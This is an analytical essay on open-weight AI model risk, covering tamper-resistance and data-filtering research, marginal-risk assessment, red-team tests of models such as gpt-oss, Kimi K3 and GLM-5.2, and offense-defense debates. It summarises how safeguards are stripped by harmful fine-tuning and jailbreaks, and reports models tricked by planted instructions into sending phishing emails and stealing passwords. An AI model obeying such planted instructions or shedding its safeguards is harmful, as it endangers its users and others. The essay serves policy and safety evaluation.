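Most people who want an unrestricted model can download one that someone else has altered. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with the safeguards deliberately removed, and that hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss have appeared since its release. Safeguards that are hard to remove therefore offer less protection than they seem to, because one skilled person can remove them and share the result with everyone else.

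### Training a model to resist modification

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make safeguards last. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, sorted fifteen of them into two strategies. Under "anchoring", the developer prepares the model so that training on harmful examples has little effect. Under "self-destruction", that training makes the model comply with harmful requests but also ruins its general abilities, so it is useless to the attacker.

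Researchers tested six defences against harmful fine-tuning on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using three training settings, for 72 runs in total. In each run, they trained the protected model on 9,000 harmful examples, going through the full set three times. All 72 models ended up more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1, under the most aggressive setting, the six protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, while the unprotected model reached 0.528.

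Zloczower and colleagues argue that the developer is at a disadvantage because it has to choose a defence before release and design it against an attack of some limited length or kind. Once the weights are public, an attacker can train for longer than the defence was designed to withstand.

One defence held on one model, where harmfulness never rose above 0.069. But that model had lost much of its general ability before the attack began, scoring 0.425 against 0.664 for the unprotected version. In some other runs, the attack damaged the model. The study used only one set of harmful examples and ran each attack once per setting, so the exact figures could change. It also cannot show whether the successful defence would hold against a longer attack.

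Hossain and colleagues found a similar trade-off. A method called TAR lowered the worst score after an attack by 0.12, but the protected model scored about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 without protection. Some defences did much better against a weak attack that used short training and only 2% harmful examples. One, tuned for that attack, cut the harmfulness of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences could help a company whose training data accidentally contains a little harmful material, but someone who wants a harmful model can train on as much of it as they like.

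### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with knowledge related to biological weapons. They flagged training documents that contained several terms from a list, then used a small classifier to select which of those to remove. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The two-stage filter needed less than 1% as much computing as training.

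The team then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on the full set. It tested them on harmless biology questions that overlap with weapons work. On the harder version of the test, in which the models could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as the models trained on the full set.

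The team then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining. Adding deliberately false biology to the training data gave no convincing benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores.

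A tenfold improvement is substantial, but the attack was still cheap. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour. The main obstacles would therefore be finding the right texts and knowing how to use them, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of a barrier the need for data is.

Later studies have mostly supported filtering:

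- *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual words and word pieces instead of whole documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore the knowledge as after "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. However, larger models needed less retraining in proportion to the computing that had gone into them.
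- *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the data for models of 35 million to 3 billion parameters. The cost of restoring the lost ability rose with model size.
- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with training that actively makes the model worse at the unwanted subject. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone.

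The first and third of these used ordinary medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. All the models were also far smaller than Kimi K3.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions whether missing knowledge is what makes filtered models slow to retrain. Different sets of weights can produce the same outputs yet respond differently to further training. In short attacks on the *Deep Ignorance* models, a rearrangement of the weights that took little compute erased or reversed filtering's advantage. These attacks lasted only 293 steps, so they do not show that filtered models are easy to retrain. But a developer cannot assume that a model will resist an attack just because its training data never contained the dangerous material.

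### What filtering cannot do

Filtering a model's training data does not help when the user supplies the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. A technique called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this. But no defence the team tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

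They add that someone who can already find the right paper may have little need for the model. That is reasonable for a single fact, but less so for a project that requires finding and combining hundreds of papers. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model with no background in biology may also search badly. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

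Filtering also seems to work for a broad field of science, but less well for narrow scientific topics or for general behaviour such as toxic language. Hacking is an especially difficult case, because the same ability to find flaws can be used to fix them or exploit them. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how well developers filter their data. OpenAI said it had removed harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from gpt-oss's training data, but Casper and colleagues cite a study that found the filtering ineffective. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. OpenAI did fine-tune gpt-oss for malicious tasks before release to see how dangerous it could become. As of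 March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test.

### Knowledge in removable modules

A model that knows nothing about viruses cannot help a vaccine laboratory. A developer that uses filtering has to train two models to have one version with virology and one without, which is why Anthropic calls filtering a "blunt instrument". *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative called GRAM, which the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic.

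GRAM adds a small module to every layer of the model for each sensitive field. When the training text is about virology, the model uses both its general weights and its virology modules to make predictions, but training updates the modules more often than the general weights. Most of what the model learns about viruses therefore ends up in the modules. The developer can later delete the virology modules and keep a model that behaves much as if it had never seen the virology texts.

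The team tested GRAM on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. With its modules switched on or off, this one model could match five separately filtered models, using a fifth of the training compute. The deleted knowledge was about as hard to restore as in a filtered model, whereas a model treated with an unlearning method recovered almost all of it. In further tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM removed knowledge more effectively from larger models, and retraining was less able to restore it. When half the training data was not labelled by field, GRAM removed knowledge better than filtering did.

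A developer could use the method to publish a model's general weights and keep the virology module on its own servers for approved laboratories. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has mentioned the method as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. But it would not stop users from supplying the missing texts themselves, and if the module leaked, the developer could not recall it either.

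The method is also at an early stage. Anthropic has not applied it to its production models, and the team has not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions. The tests measured how well models predict text on a subject, not whether they could help with an attack. After deletion, larger models fell further behind an unfiltered model of the same size, but they still predicted text on the deleted subjects better than smaller models did.

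### Closed models lose control too

Keeping the weights private does not guarantee control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 7% chance. On a hosted model, however, the developer can record the failures and may close the account before the tenth attempt. This mostly slows attackers down, because they can open new accounts.

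Attackers can also exploit hosted fine-tuning. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites a team that removed a closed model's protections through the developer's own fine-tuning service. Researchers have also found ways to disguise harmful training data so that it passes the developer's checks. But the altered model stays on the developer's servers, where the company can monitor and delete it. *MAIAM* concludes that the problem affects both open and closed models, but that removing protections is far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public.

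Theft of a closed model's weights would eliminate most of the difference between closed and open release, since a thief can do everything a downloader can. Amodei quotes Vice President Vance as saying that authoritarian regimes have "stolen and used AI" for military and surveillance purposes, though in the quoted passage Vance does not say whether they took weights. A government that steals a model has good reasons not to share it, so theft would probably put the model in far fewer hands than publication would, but this matters little if the thief is the main danger. Even without stealing the weights, rivals can copy some of a closed model's abilities by training their own model on its outputs.

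Keeping weights private does not prevent accidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. Tech Policy Press concedes that closed models also carry serious risks, and wants the same safety duties to apply to open and closed models.

The difference between open and closed models is fairly small for a skilled attacker who wants one question answered. It is much larger for someone running a hacking campaign for several weeks, who needs the model to carry out thousands of requests. On a hosted model, each request gives the developer another chance to notice. The difference is greatest once someone has discovered a problem, because the developer can fix a hosted model for every customer at once, but the flaw remains in any copy of a published model that people keep. If a company does not monitor its customers, though, keeping the weights private gives it little protection against misuse beyond the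 ability to turn the model off once someone else reports the harm.

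## How much risk a release adds

When a developer loses control of a model, the loss matters only if people can then do harm that they could not do as easily before. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds little danger in a world full of lock-picking videos. Researchers call the harm that a release adds, beyond what people could already do with existing tools and models, its marginal risk:

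marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it does not

Most of the disagreement is about the second term, because it depends on what people would use instead. They might use a search engine, a closed model whose safeguards they can sometimes get round, or an older open-weight model. The same release can look alarming compared with one of these and trivial compared with another.

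*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for estimating marginal risk. The US government borrowed the paper's definition of marginal risk a few months later. The 25 authors included employees of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, which have an interest in open release, but they adapted the method from ordinary computer security.

### The six steps

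The method covers one kind of misuse at a time, such as phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into giving up passwords or money.

1. **The threat.** Analysts specify who would do what, and with what resources. A lone fraudster and a state intelligence service would use a model differently.
2. **Existing risk.** They estimate how much phishing would happen without open-weight models. There was plenty before any of them existed.
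3. **Existing defences.** They list what already protects people, such as spam filters and laws against fraud.
4. **Evidence of added risk.** They ask what open-weight models add, given the first three answers. If a filter catches a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it, the model may add little.
5. **Ease of defence.** They consider how people could respond to the new risk, perhaps by using the same models to detect fraud.
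6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** They state what the estimate takes for granted, such as how quickly criminals adapt or how cheap models will become.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and judged six of them incomplete. They argued that none of the six, taken alone, showed that open-weight models had made the world more dangerous, but they did not call the studies wrong.

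Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases themselves. In the first, attackers use a model to find flaws in software. Attackers already had automatic tools for this, including fuzzers, which feed a program large amounts of odd input until it breaks. Defenders can run the same tools first, and many companies pay outsiders to report flaws. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open-weight models this way. Closed models offered less protection than one might expect, because a developer that monitors its customers may struggle to tell attackers from people searching for flaws legitimately. They rated the added risk as low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

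The second case was sexual images of real people made without their consent, where the team found considerable added risk and no easy defence. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used an older technique to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But open-weight image models let people with no editing skill produce such images of a particular person. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can realistically stop them spreading.

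The two ratings are far apart, even though nobody can recall the weights in either case. A government therefore learns very little from a general claim that open-weight models are dangerous or safe.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their method is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It offers no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits, and it cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

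### How small steps add up

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and the internet, used a stricter definition in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). A risk counts as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from each of three sources: closed models, other technology such as search engines, and open-weight models that are already public. The last condition matters because a new law cannot recall weights that are already public, so it can prevent only the harm that new releases would add.

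That condition can also hide a large change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals using search engines and ordinary software carry out 10 serious attacks of some kind each year. Closed models, whose safeguards sometimes fail, raise the number to 14. Developers then publish 16 open-weight models over several years, each slightly better than the last, and each release adds one attack a year, bringing the annual total to 30.

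| Baseline for the sixteenth release | Attacks a year under the baseline | Attacks a year after the release | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first fifteen open-weight models | 29 | 30 | 1 |
| Closed models but no open-weight ones | 14 | 30 | 16 |
| No AI models at all | 10 | 30 | 20 |

Compared with the models already public, the sixteenth release raises the number of attacks by about 3%. If testers cannot reliably detect a difference of fewer than three attacks, they will report no added risk, and they would have reported the same for all fifteen earlier models. Yet together, the open-weight models have more than doubled the number of attacks. The percentage increase also fell from 7% for the first release to 3% for the last, although each release added exactly one attack.

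Both comparisons are useful, but for different decisions. A developer that withholds the sixteenth model prevents one attack a year, so the small figure applies to its decision. A government choosing a policy on open release has to add up all the releases the policy would affect. If sixteen more models are on the way, its choice affects another sixteen attacks a year, even though each developer can truthfully say that its own model hardly matters.

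A regulator could avoid the problem by setting a limit on total risk, or by comparing every new model with the world as it was on a fixed date. With a limit of 20 attacks a year, the first six releases would go ahead and the seventh would not. NTIA saw part of the problem when it warned that its approach did not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems already existed.

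### The 2023 hackathon on pandemic viruses

One of the studies that Kapoor and colleagues judged incomplete was an early test of whether an open-weight model could help someone cause a pandemic. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) reports a hackathon at MIT in which 17 participants had one to three hours to work out how to obtain the influenza virus that killed 50 to 100 million people in 1918. Some participants knew no biology and others were graduate students in synthetic biology, but none specialised in viruses. The team chose this virus partly because most people now have some immunity to related strains, so a release today would probably not spread.

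Participants questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2 70B side by side. One had Meta's safety training. Other developers had fine-tuned the second to answer everything, and the team trained it further on virology papers, which made no noticeable difference. The team wanted to imitate a future model with near-perfect safeguards, which would refuse any dangerous request. Because Llama 2 could recognise only the obvious ones, participants were told to state openly that they were planning an attack. Eleven of the 17 followed this instruction closely.

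The original model refused almost every malicious request, and the altered one answered nearly all of them. No participant obtained all the necessary information, although one came very close, and all but one found the altered model much more useful. It also invented sources and facts, which wasted a considerable amount of their time. When members of the team tested it, they got all the key information for one route in less than an hour, but they already knew which answers to ignore.

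The experiment had no group that used only the internet. Every participant had both models and could also search the web, so the results show what Meta's safety training held back but not how much Llama 2 added to a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues found that the study did not address the existing risk or provide evidence of added risk. They cited two 2024 studies that compared language models with the internet, and neither found that the models significantly improved access to the information needed for a biological attack.

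Gopal and colleagues had expected this objection. They argued that a model saves people from searching through many pages, explains difficult subjects to non-experts and helps them judge quickly whether a plan could work, not that the information was unavailable elsewhere. "Ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior," they wrote. That is plausible, so "it's all on the internet" is a weak reply on its own. But the team could have tested the argument by giving another group only a search engine and comparing how far and how fast each group got.

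The hackathon is better evidence about safeguards than about pandemic risk. Gopal and colleagues accepted that 2023 models had arguably not reached the level at which open release does more harm than good, but they forecast that future models would.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI faced the same question in 2025 with a much more capable model, gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how, before publishing the model, the company tried to make the most dangerous version of it that it could, and then tested that version.

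OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and more than a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without damaging its general abilities. For biology, they trained it further on expert material and on searching the web. For hacking, they used 264 puzzles from security competitions.

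The team used two baselines. One was a group of existing open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The other was o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests.

The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal biology tests and scored lower on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but not by much. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. On most of the internal tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at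 or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss.

The hacking training made little difference. The altered model still performed worse than o3, and every model failed on every simulated network unless the testers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. Someone searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but they would be hard to hide on a live network.

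OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the altered model did not reach High capability in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company then published the weights.

This is a much better test than measuring how often the released model refuses, because a criminal can remove the refusals. The comparisons with other models are less reliable. A version of o3 that never refuses stands in for an attacker who has completely defeated OpenAI's safeguards. If real attackers do worse than that, closed models help them less than the test suggests, and gpt-oss adds more risk than it appears to. On the other hand, the team did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models in the same way, so it probably underestimated them and overstated what gpt-oss added. OpenAI also wanted to release gpt-oss, and it set the threshold, ran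 most of the tests and made the decision itself.

Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could gradually reach high or critical risk "even without any clear step change improvements", and advised developers to consider total risk as well as marginal risk. Some of their tests had error margins of several percentage points, so each release could fall within the margin of error of the last, as in the invented example, while total risk kept rising. They also expected that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace.

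### What governments found in Chinese models

Governments have produced much of the public evidence on the strongest Chinese models. In September 2025 CAISI, the US testing body, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common method of bypassing refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

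The 94% figure is fairly weak evidence of marginal risk, because a determined criminal can train away the refusals of any open-weight model, including gpt-oss, one of the four American models in the comparison. The result matters more for casual misuse of copies that companies host. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material it was given. In a simulation, models tricked this way sent phishing emails and stole passwords. This endangers people who use the model for honest work, a risk that a comparison of what criminals can do would miss.

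The Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates", which is a reason to read them with some care. CAISI's later work is harder to dismiss as a choice of convenient tests, because it committed to a set of benchmarks in advance when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026. CAISI found that the model was eight months behind closed ones, compared with only about two months by DeepSeek's own figures. The model nearly matched the best American model on school mathematics competitions, but it solved only 32% of a set of hacking puzzles, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5.

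The next leading open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was closer to the closed models. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its hacking abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. It refused most plainly malicious requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, with no criminal purpose stated.

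GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI graded how willing the model was to answer and how detailed its answers were, but did not check whether they were correct. The biology results therefore do not show whether a novice would get further with GLM-5.2 than with a search engine. The hackathon did not make that comparison either.

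Kimi K3, which came out a month later, shows how the choice of baseline affects the assessment of a release. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, it scored 32% on a benchmark of building attacks from known browser flaws, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. It also got further through their simulated company network. That is a clear improvement over GLM-5.2, but it looks less important compared with closed models. Four that were already public had taken over the same network, and the best two did so in six and seven of ten attempts, compared with one for Kimi K3.

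However, the testers had turned off the filters on the American closed models to measure the models' full ability. Ordinary customers get those models with the filters on. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. For a criminal who cannot get round an American company's filters, Kimi K3 may be the most capable hacking model available, even though it ranks well below the closed ones. Its marginal risk could therefore be higher than its ranking suggests.

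Price is another part of marginal risk that test scores leave out. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one long attempt on the simulated network at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. The DeepSeek model did not get as far, so its low price would appeal mostly to criminals looking for many easy targets.

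These evaluations measure what models can do in a laboratory. They give strong evidence that open-weight models are getting better at hacking, but weak evidence about how many more attacks will follow. An estimate of the increase in attacks would also need to account for real defenders and how many people want to carry out such attacks.

### Harms that have already happened

The clearest evidence of added harm concerns sexual images. NTIA found in 2024 that people were already using open-weight models to make child sexual abuse images and sexual images of real people without their consent. It concluded that these models add to the risk posed by closed models and older technology because people can make such images faster and in greater numbers.

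Before these models existed, making a realistic fake took time and skill with editing software. Now someone can fine-tune a free model on a set of photographs and produce as many images as they like. Many of the victims have never shared a nude picture. NTIA warned that the flood of images could overwhelm both the platforms that remove them and the police who investigate child abuse. That would also harm children in real photographs, whose cases would wait longer.

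NTIA's report was officially about models with at least tens of billions of parameters, but its best-documented harm, abuse images of children, came from smaller ones. People used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image model with 860 million parameters, to make such images, and its training data also turned out to contain them.

Closed models also contribute to such harms. The fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed model. Its developer could at least block similar requests after learning of the problem.

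The evidence on fraud is less clear. NTIA thought that open-weight models might help attackers most in the near term with phishing and similar tricks. A model can write a convincing message in any language, and a cloned voice can make a telephone scam more believable. But closed models can do this too. The fake recording of President Biden that told New Hampshire voters to stay at home in January 2024 was made with a proprietary voice-cloning service. Showing that open weights have added to fraud is hard because researchers can seldom tell from a scam email which model the criminals used or whether they could have managed without it.

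For disinformation, the added risk may be smaller still. Some researchers told NTIA that the hard part of a propaganda campaign is getting people to see it, and that cheaper writing does little to help. Others expected larger and better-targeted campaigns. NTIA called the assessments mixed.

### Whether NTIA's grounds still hold

In July 2024, after reading 332 public comments, NTIA advised against restricting open weights, a finding that Lessig accepted. It said there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It based this advice on its judgement that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than people could get from the internet. It also judged that the added risk from hacking was unclear, because attackers already had good free tools. Finally, it thought models were changing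 too quickly for anyone to predict the balance of risks and benefits, and that a ban would prevent some of the research needed to find out.

The judgement about weapons is now out of date, at least for closed models. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product released in July 2025, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. CAISI found the open-weight GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which came out five months after ChatGPT Agent. Some open-weight models can therefore probably give more help with biology than anything NTIA considered. But this is an inference from general ability, and CAISI did not test what a novice could achieve with GLM-5.2. The case that open weights add little biological risk has become weaker, though no one has measured how much they add.

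The change in hacking ability is better documented. Every model in OpenAI's 2025 study failed its simulated networks without hints, and a year later an open-weight model took over a different simulated network on its own. Kapoor and colleagues' low rating for software flaws is from early 2024 and should not be applied to Kimi K3 without redoing the analysis. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that risks were increasing as Chinese models became more capable, and that ordinary tests might miss some differences in their behaviour and security. However, much of the committee's concern is a separate risk, that American companies will become dependent on Chinese suppliers. An American open-weight model would avoid that risk but be just as useful to a hacker.

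NTIA itself pointed out a weakness in the argument from uncertainty. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model might appear only after its release, when a government may no longer be able to act on it. Testing models before release partly addresses this problem. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before the weights came out. Their assessment compares Kimi K3 with other models but does not set a score at which a release would be too dangerous.

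NTIA had recommended thresholds of this kind. For each risk, it wanted the government to choose warning signs, decide in advance what level would call for action, and prepare possible responses. It would consider restrictions once the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. Better hacking scores alone do not establish that, because they measure only part of the risk and none of the benefit.

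NTIA also wanted the government to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. UK AISI put this lag at four to seven months for hacking. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that the model was probably six months behind overall, but added that "the months are denser now", meaning that closed models improve more in a month than they used to. To pass a law before an open-weight model catches up, a legislature that needs a year would have to start before any closed model had the ability.

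NTIA admitted in 2024 that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. CAISI's evaluations show that the government has since gained some of that capacity. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not published it. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the framework contained the thresholds NTIA had asked for in 2024.

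## Whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more

If defenders gain more than attackers from a model that is good at hacking, publishing it could make everyone safer. Many supporters of open weights expect this because they think it happened with open-source software.

### The argument from open-source software

Open-source software benefits when strangers find flaws in the code, because users can then install a fix, called a patch. Secret code is less safe than it seems, because attackers can find flaws by probing the finished program, while fewer people are looking for flaws to fix them.

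Openness helps defenders more than attackers only under certain conditions. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's comparison of open-source programmers with armies. Software flaws are hard to keep secret, and news of one prompts programmers to fix it. An army does not publish the location of its land mines, because outsiders have little to teach it and the enemy would learn a lot.

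Supporters of open weights group AI with software in this comparison. David Siegel of the investment firm Two Sigma wrote in Fortune (2026) that "AI is software". NVIDIA and the other companies that signed the July 2026 industry letter wrote that open-source software had shown that transparency "can be more secure than obscurity".

People made the same argument in 2019, when OpenAI delayed publishing the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared a flood of fake news and reviews. OpenAI called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the computer-security term for telling a program's maker about a flaw before the public. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published their copy. One of them objected that delays for software flaws often last only about a month.

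Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides had borrowed ideas from computer security without checking that they applied to AI. Waiting a month to publish a software flaw is useful because the maker can write a patch in that time, but nobody can write a patch that stops people believing fake news.

### Which parts carry over to weights

Outsiders can test an open-weight model as thoroughly as they like, and this part of the comparison holds up well. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) points out that these testers can look for biased or dangerous answers and publish what they find, which also helps the developers of other models.

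It is much harder for outsiders to find out why a fault occurs, because without the training data they can only guess. For example, some models overuse the word "delve", possibly because their training text contained a lot of formal Nigerian English.

Outsiders also cannot contribute fixes to a model as they do to open-source software. Intel and AMD regularly add code for their own chips to Linux, and every Linux user benefits. An outsider who fine-tunes a model cannot confidently offer the change to its developer, because nobody can predict how it would affect the rest of the model. A company that keeps its own altered version has to repeat the work whenever the developer releases a new version. Even the developer cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded.

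A deeper problem with the comparison to open-source software is that honest users want bugs removed but often want a model's dangerous abilities kept. Many of them want a model that can find flaws in software, for example, so they will not agree to remove that ability however many people inspect the model. Publishing such a model is more like publishing a hacking tool, which security researchers have often done, than like publishing a program's source code. Its effect depends on whether attackers or defenders make better use of it.

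### Lessig's nuclear comparison

Lessig told Transformer that nobody had tried to prevent nuclear annihilation by deciding to "give every country nuclear bombs". This counterexample shows that spreading a technology does not always protect people from it. Shevlane and Dafoe use a similar example. If scientists had published research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities but not much safer, because centrifuge designs do not help anyone build better bunkers.

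An AI model differs from a nuclear bomb because many people would lose something useful if a capable model were unavailable. People lose very little when governments keep bombs from them, since bombs have almost no peaceful use. Lessig could reply that nuclear technology as a whole has peaceful uses, and that governments allow the sale of power reactors under inspection while tightly restricting weapons. That is close to the graduated approach he favours for AI.

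Each nuclear bomb also needs its own uranium or plutonium, and a country that knows how to make bombs still needs factories and years of work. Model weights cost almost nothing to copy, which makes Lessig's worry more serious, because a release makes them available to every country and criminal group at once. Control is also harder because inspectors can't count copies of a file the way they can count centrifuges.

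The comparison between AI and a bomb is weakest on defence. A bomb protects its owner only by threatening retaliation, which does little against hackers or terrorists whom nobody can identify. A model, however, can find a software flaw and help write the patch before an attacker exploits it. Whether this happens often enough to outweigh the attacks that models assist depends on the field. According to the Berkman Klein Center, Lessig's essay made a more cautious claim than his interview, that applying open-source principles to AI may oversimplify the similarities. This claim is easier to support and does not depend on AI being like a bomb.

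### What decides the balance

According to Shevlane and Dafoe, a publication does little to help attackers if they would soon have had the knowledge anyway or cannot use it. It helps defenders a lot if many people will work on a solution, a good solution exists, and they can spread it easily. The people who gain most are skilled enough to use the published work but could not have produced it themselves. For model weights, that includes criminal gangs and small security teams, neither of which can afford to train a frontier model.

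The table applies these questions to their examples and adds how far a single attack can reach.

| Threat | Is there a good defence? | What it takes to spread the defence | Reach of one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Often an automatic update | Potentially every unpatched copy |
| Master key worked out from an ordinary key | Only a different lock system | New locks in every building | One building |
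| Fraud with a cloned voice | Partial, since people recognise each other by voice | New habits for everyone who uses a telephone | One victim, but cheap to repeat |
| New virus | Sometimes; HIV still has no vaccine | Making doses and giving them to people | Possibly the whole world |
| Nuclear weapon | None that is adequate | No amount of spending solves it | A city |

Openness helps defenders most in software. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively expected it to help them less in AI, because much AI misuse exploits ordinary social habits, which are harder to change than code. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) similarly concludes that open release leans more towards attack for AI than for software, though many factors make the outcome hard to predict.

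Models have become good at finding software flaws. Defenders have more advantages in software security than in other areas, so wide access should be most likely to help them there.

### Flaws found, fixed and exploited in 2026

AI has greatly increased the number of software flaws that people find. Each flaw in the public catalogue has a CVE number. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that one count for 2026 had reached 97,664 by 14 November, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. A count by the security company VulnCheck had passed 100,000 the day before. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI. Some of the longer-term growth is because more organisations are now allowed to issue CVE numbers, as the statistics site Zero Day Clock notes.

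Fixes have not kept up with the discovery of vulnerabilities. The best public record comes from Anthropic (2026), which uses its Claude models to search open-source projects and reports what they find to the people who maintain each project. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the company's figures in May, so readers can see how they changed.

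| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of flaws patched doubled. Some of the later reports were only days old, so maintainers had had little time to respond. About 30,000 more candidate flaws had not gone to maintainers. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94% of them, and Anthropic says this human checking limits the pace of the whole process.

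VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, reporting only 217 flaws fixed, 15 of them since early September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains why this count differs from the 629. The 217 are entries that Anthropic's ledger marks "fixed", while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of patches, though it does not measure how many users have installed them. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

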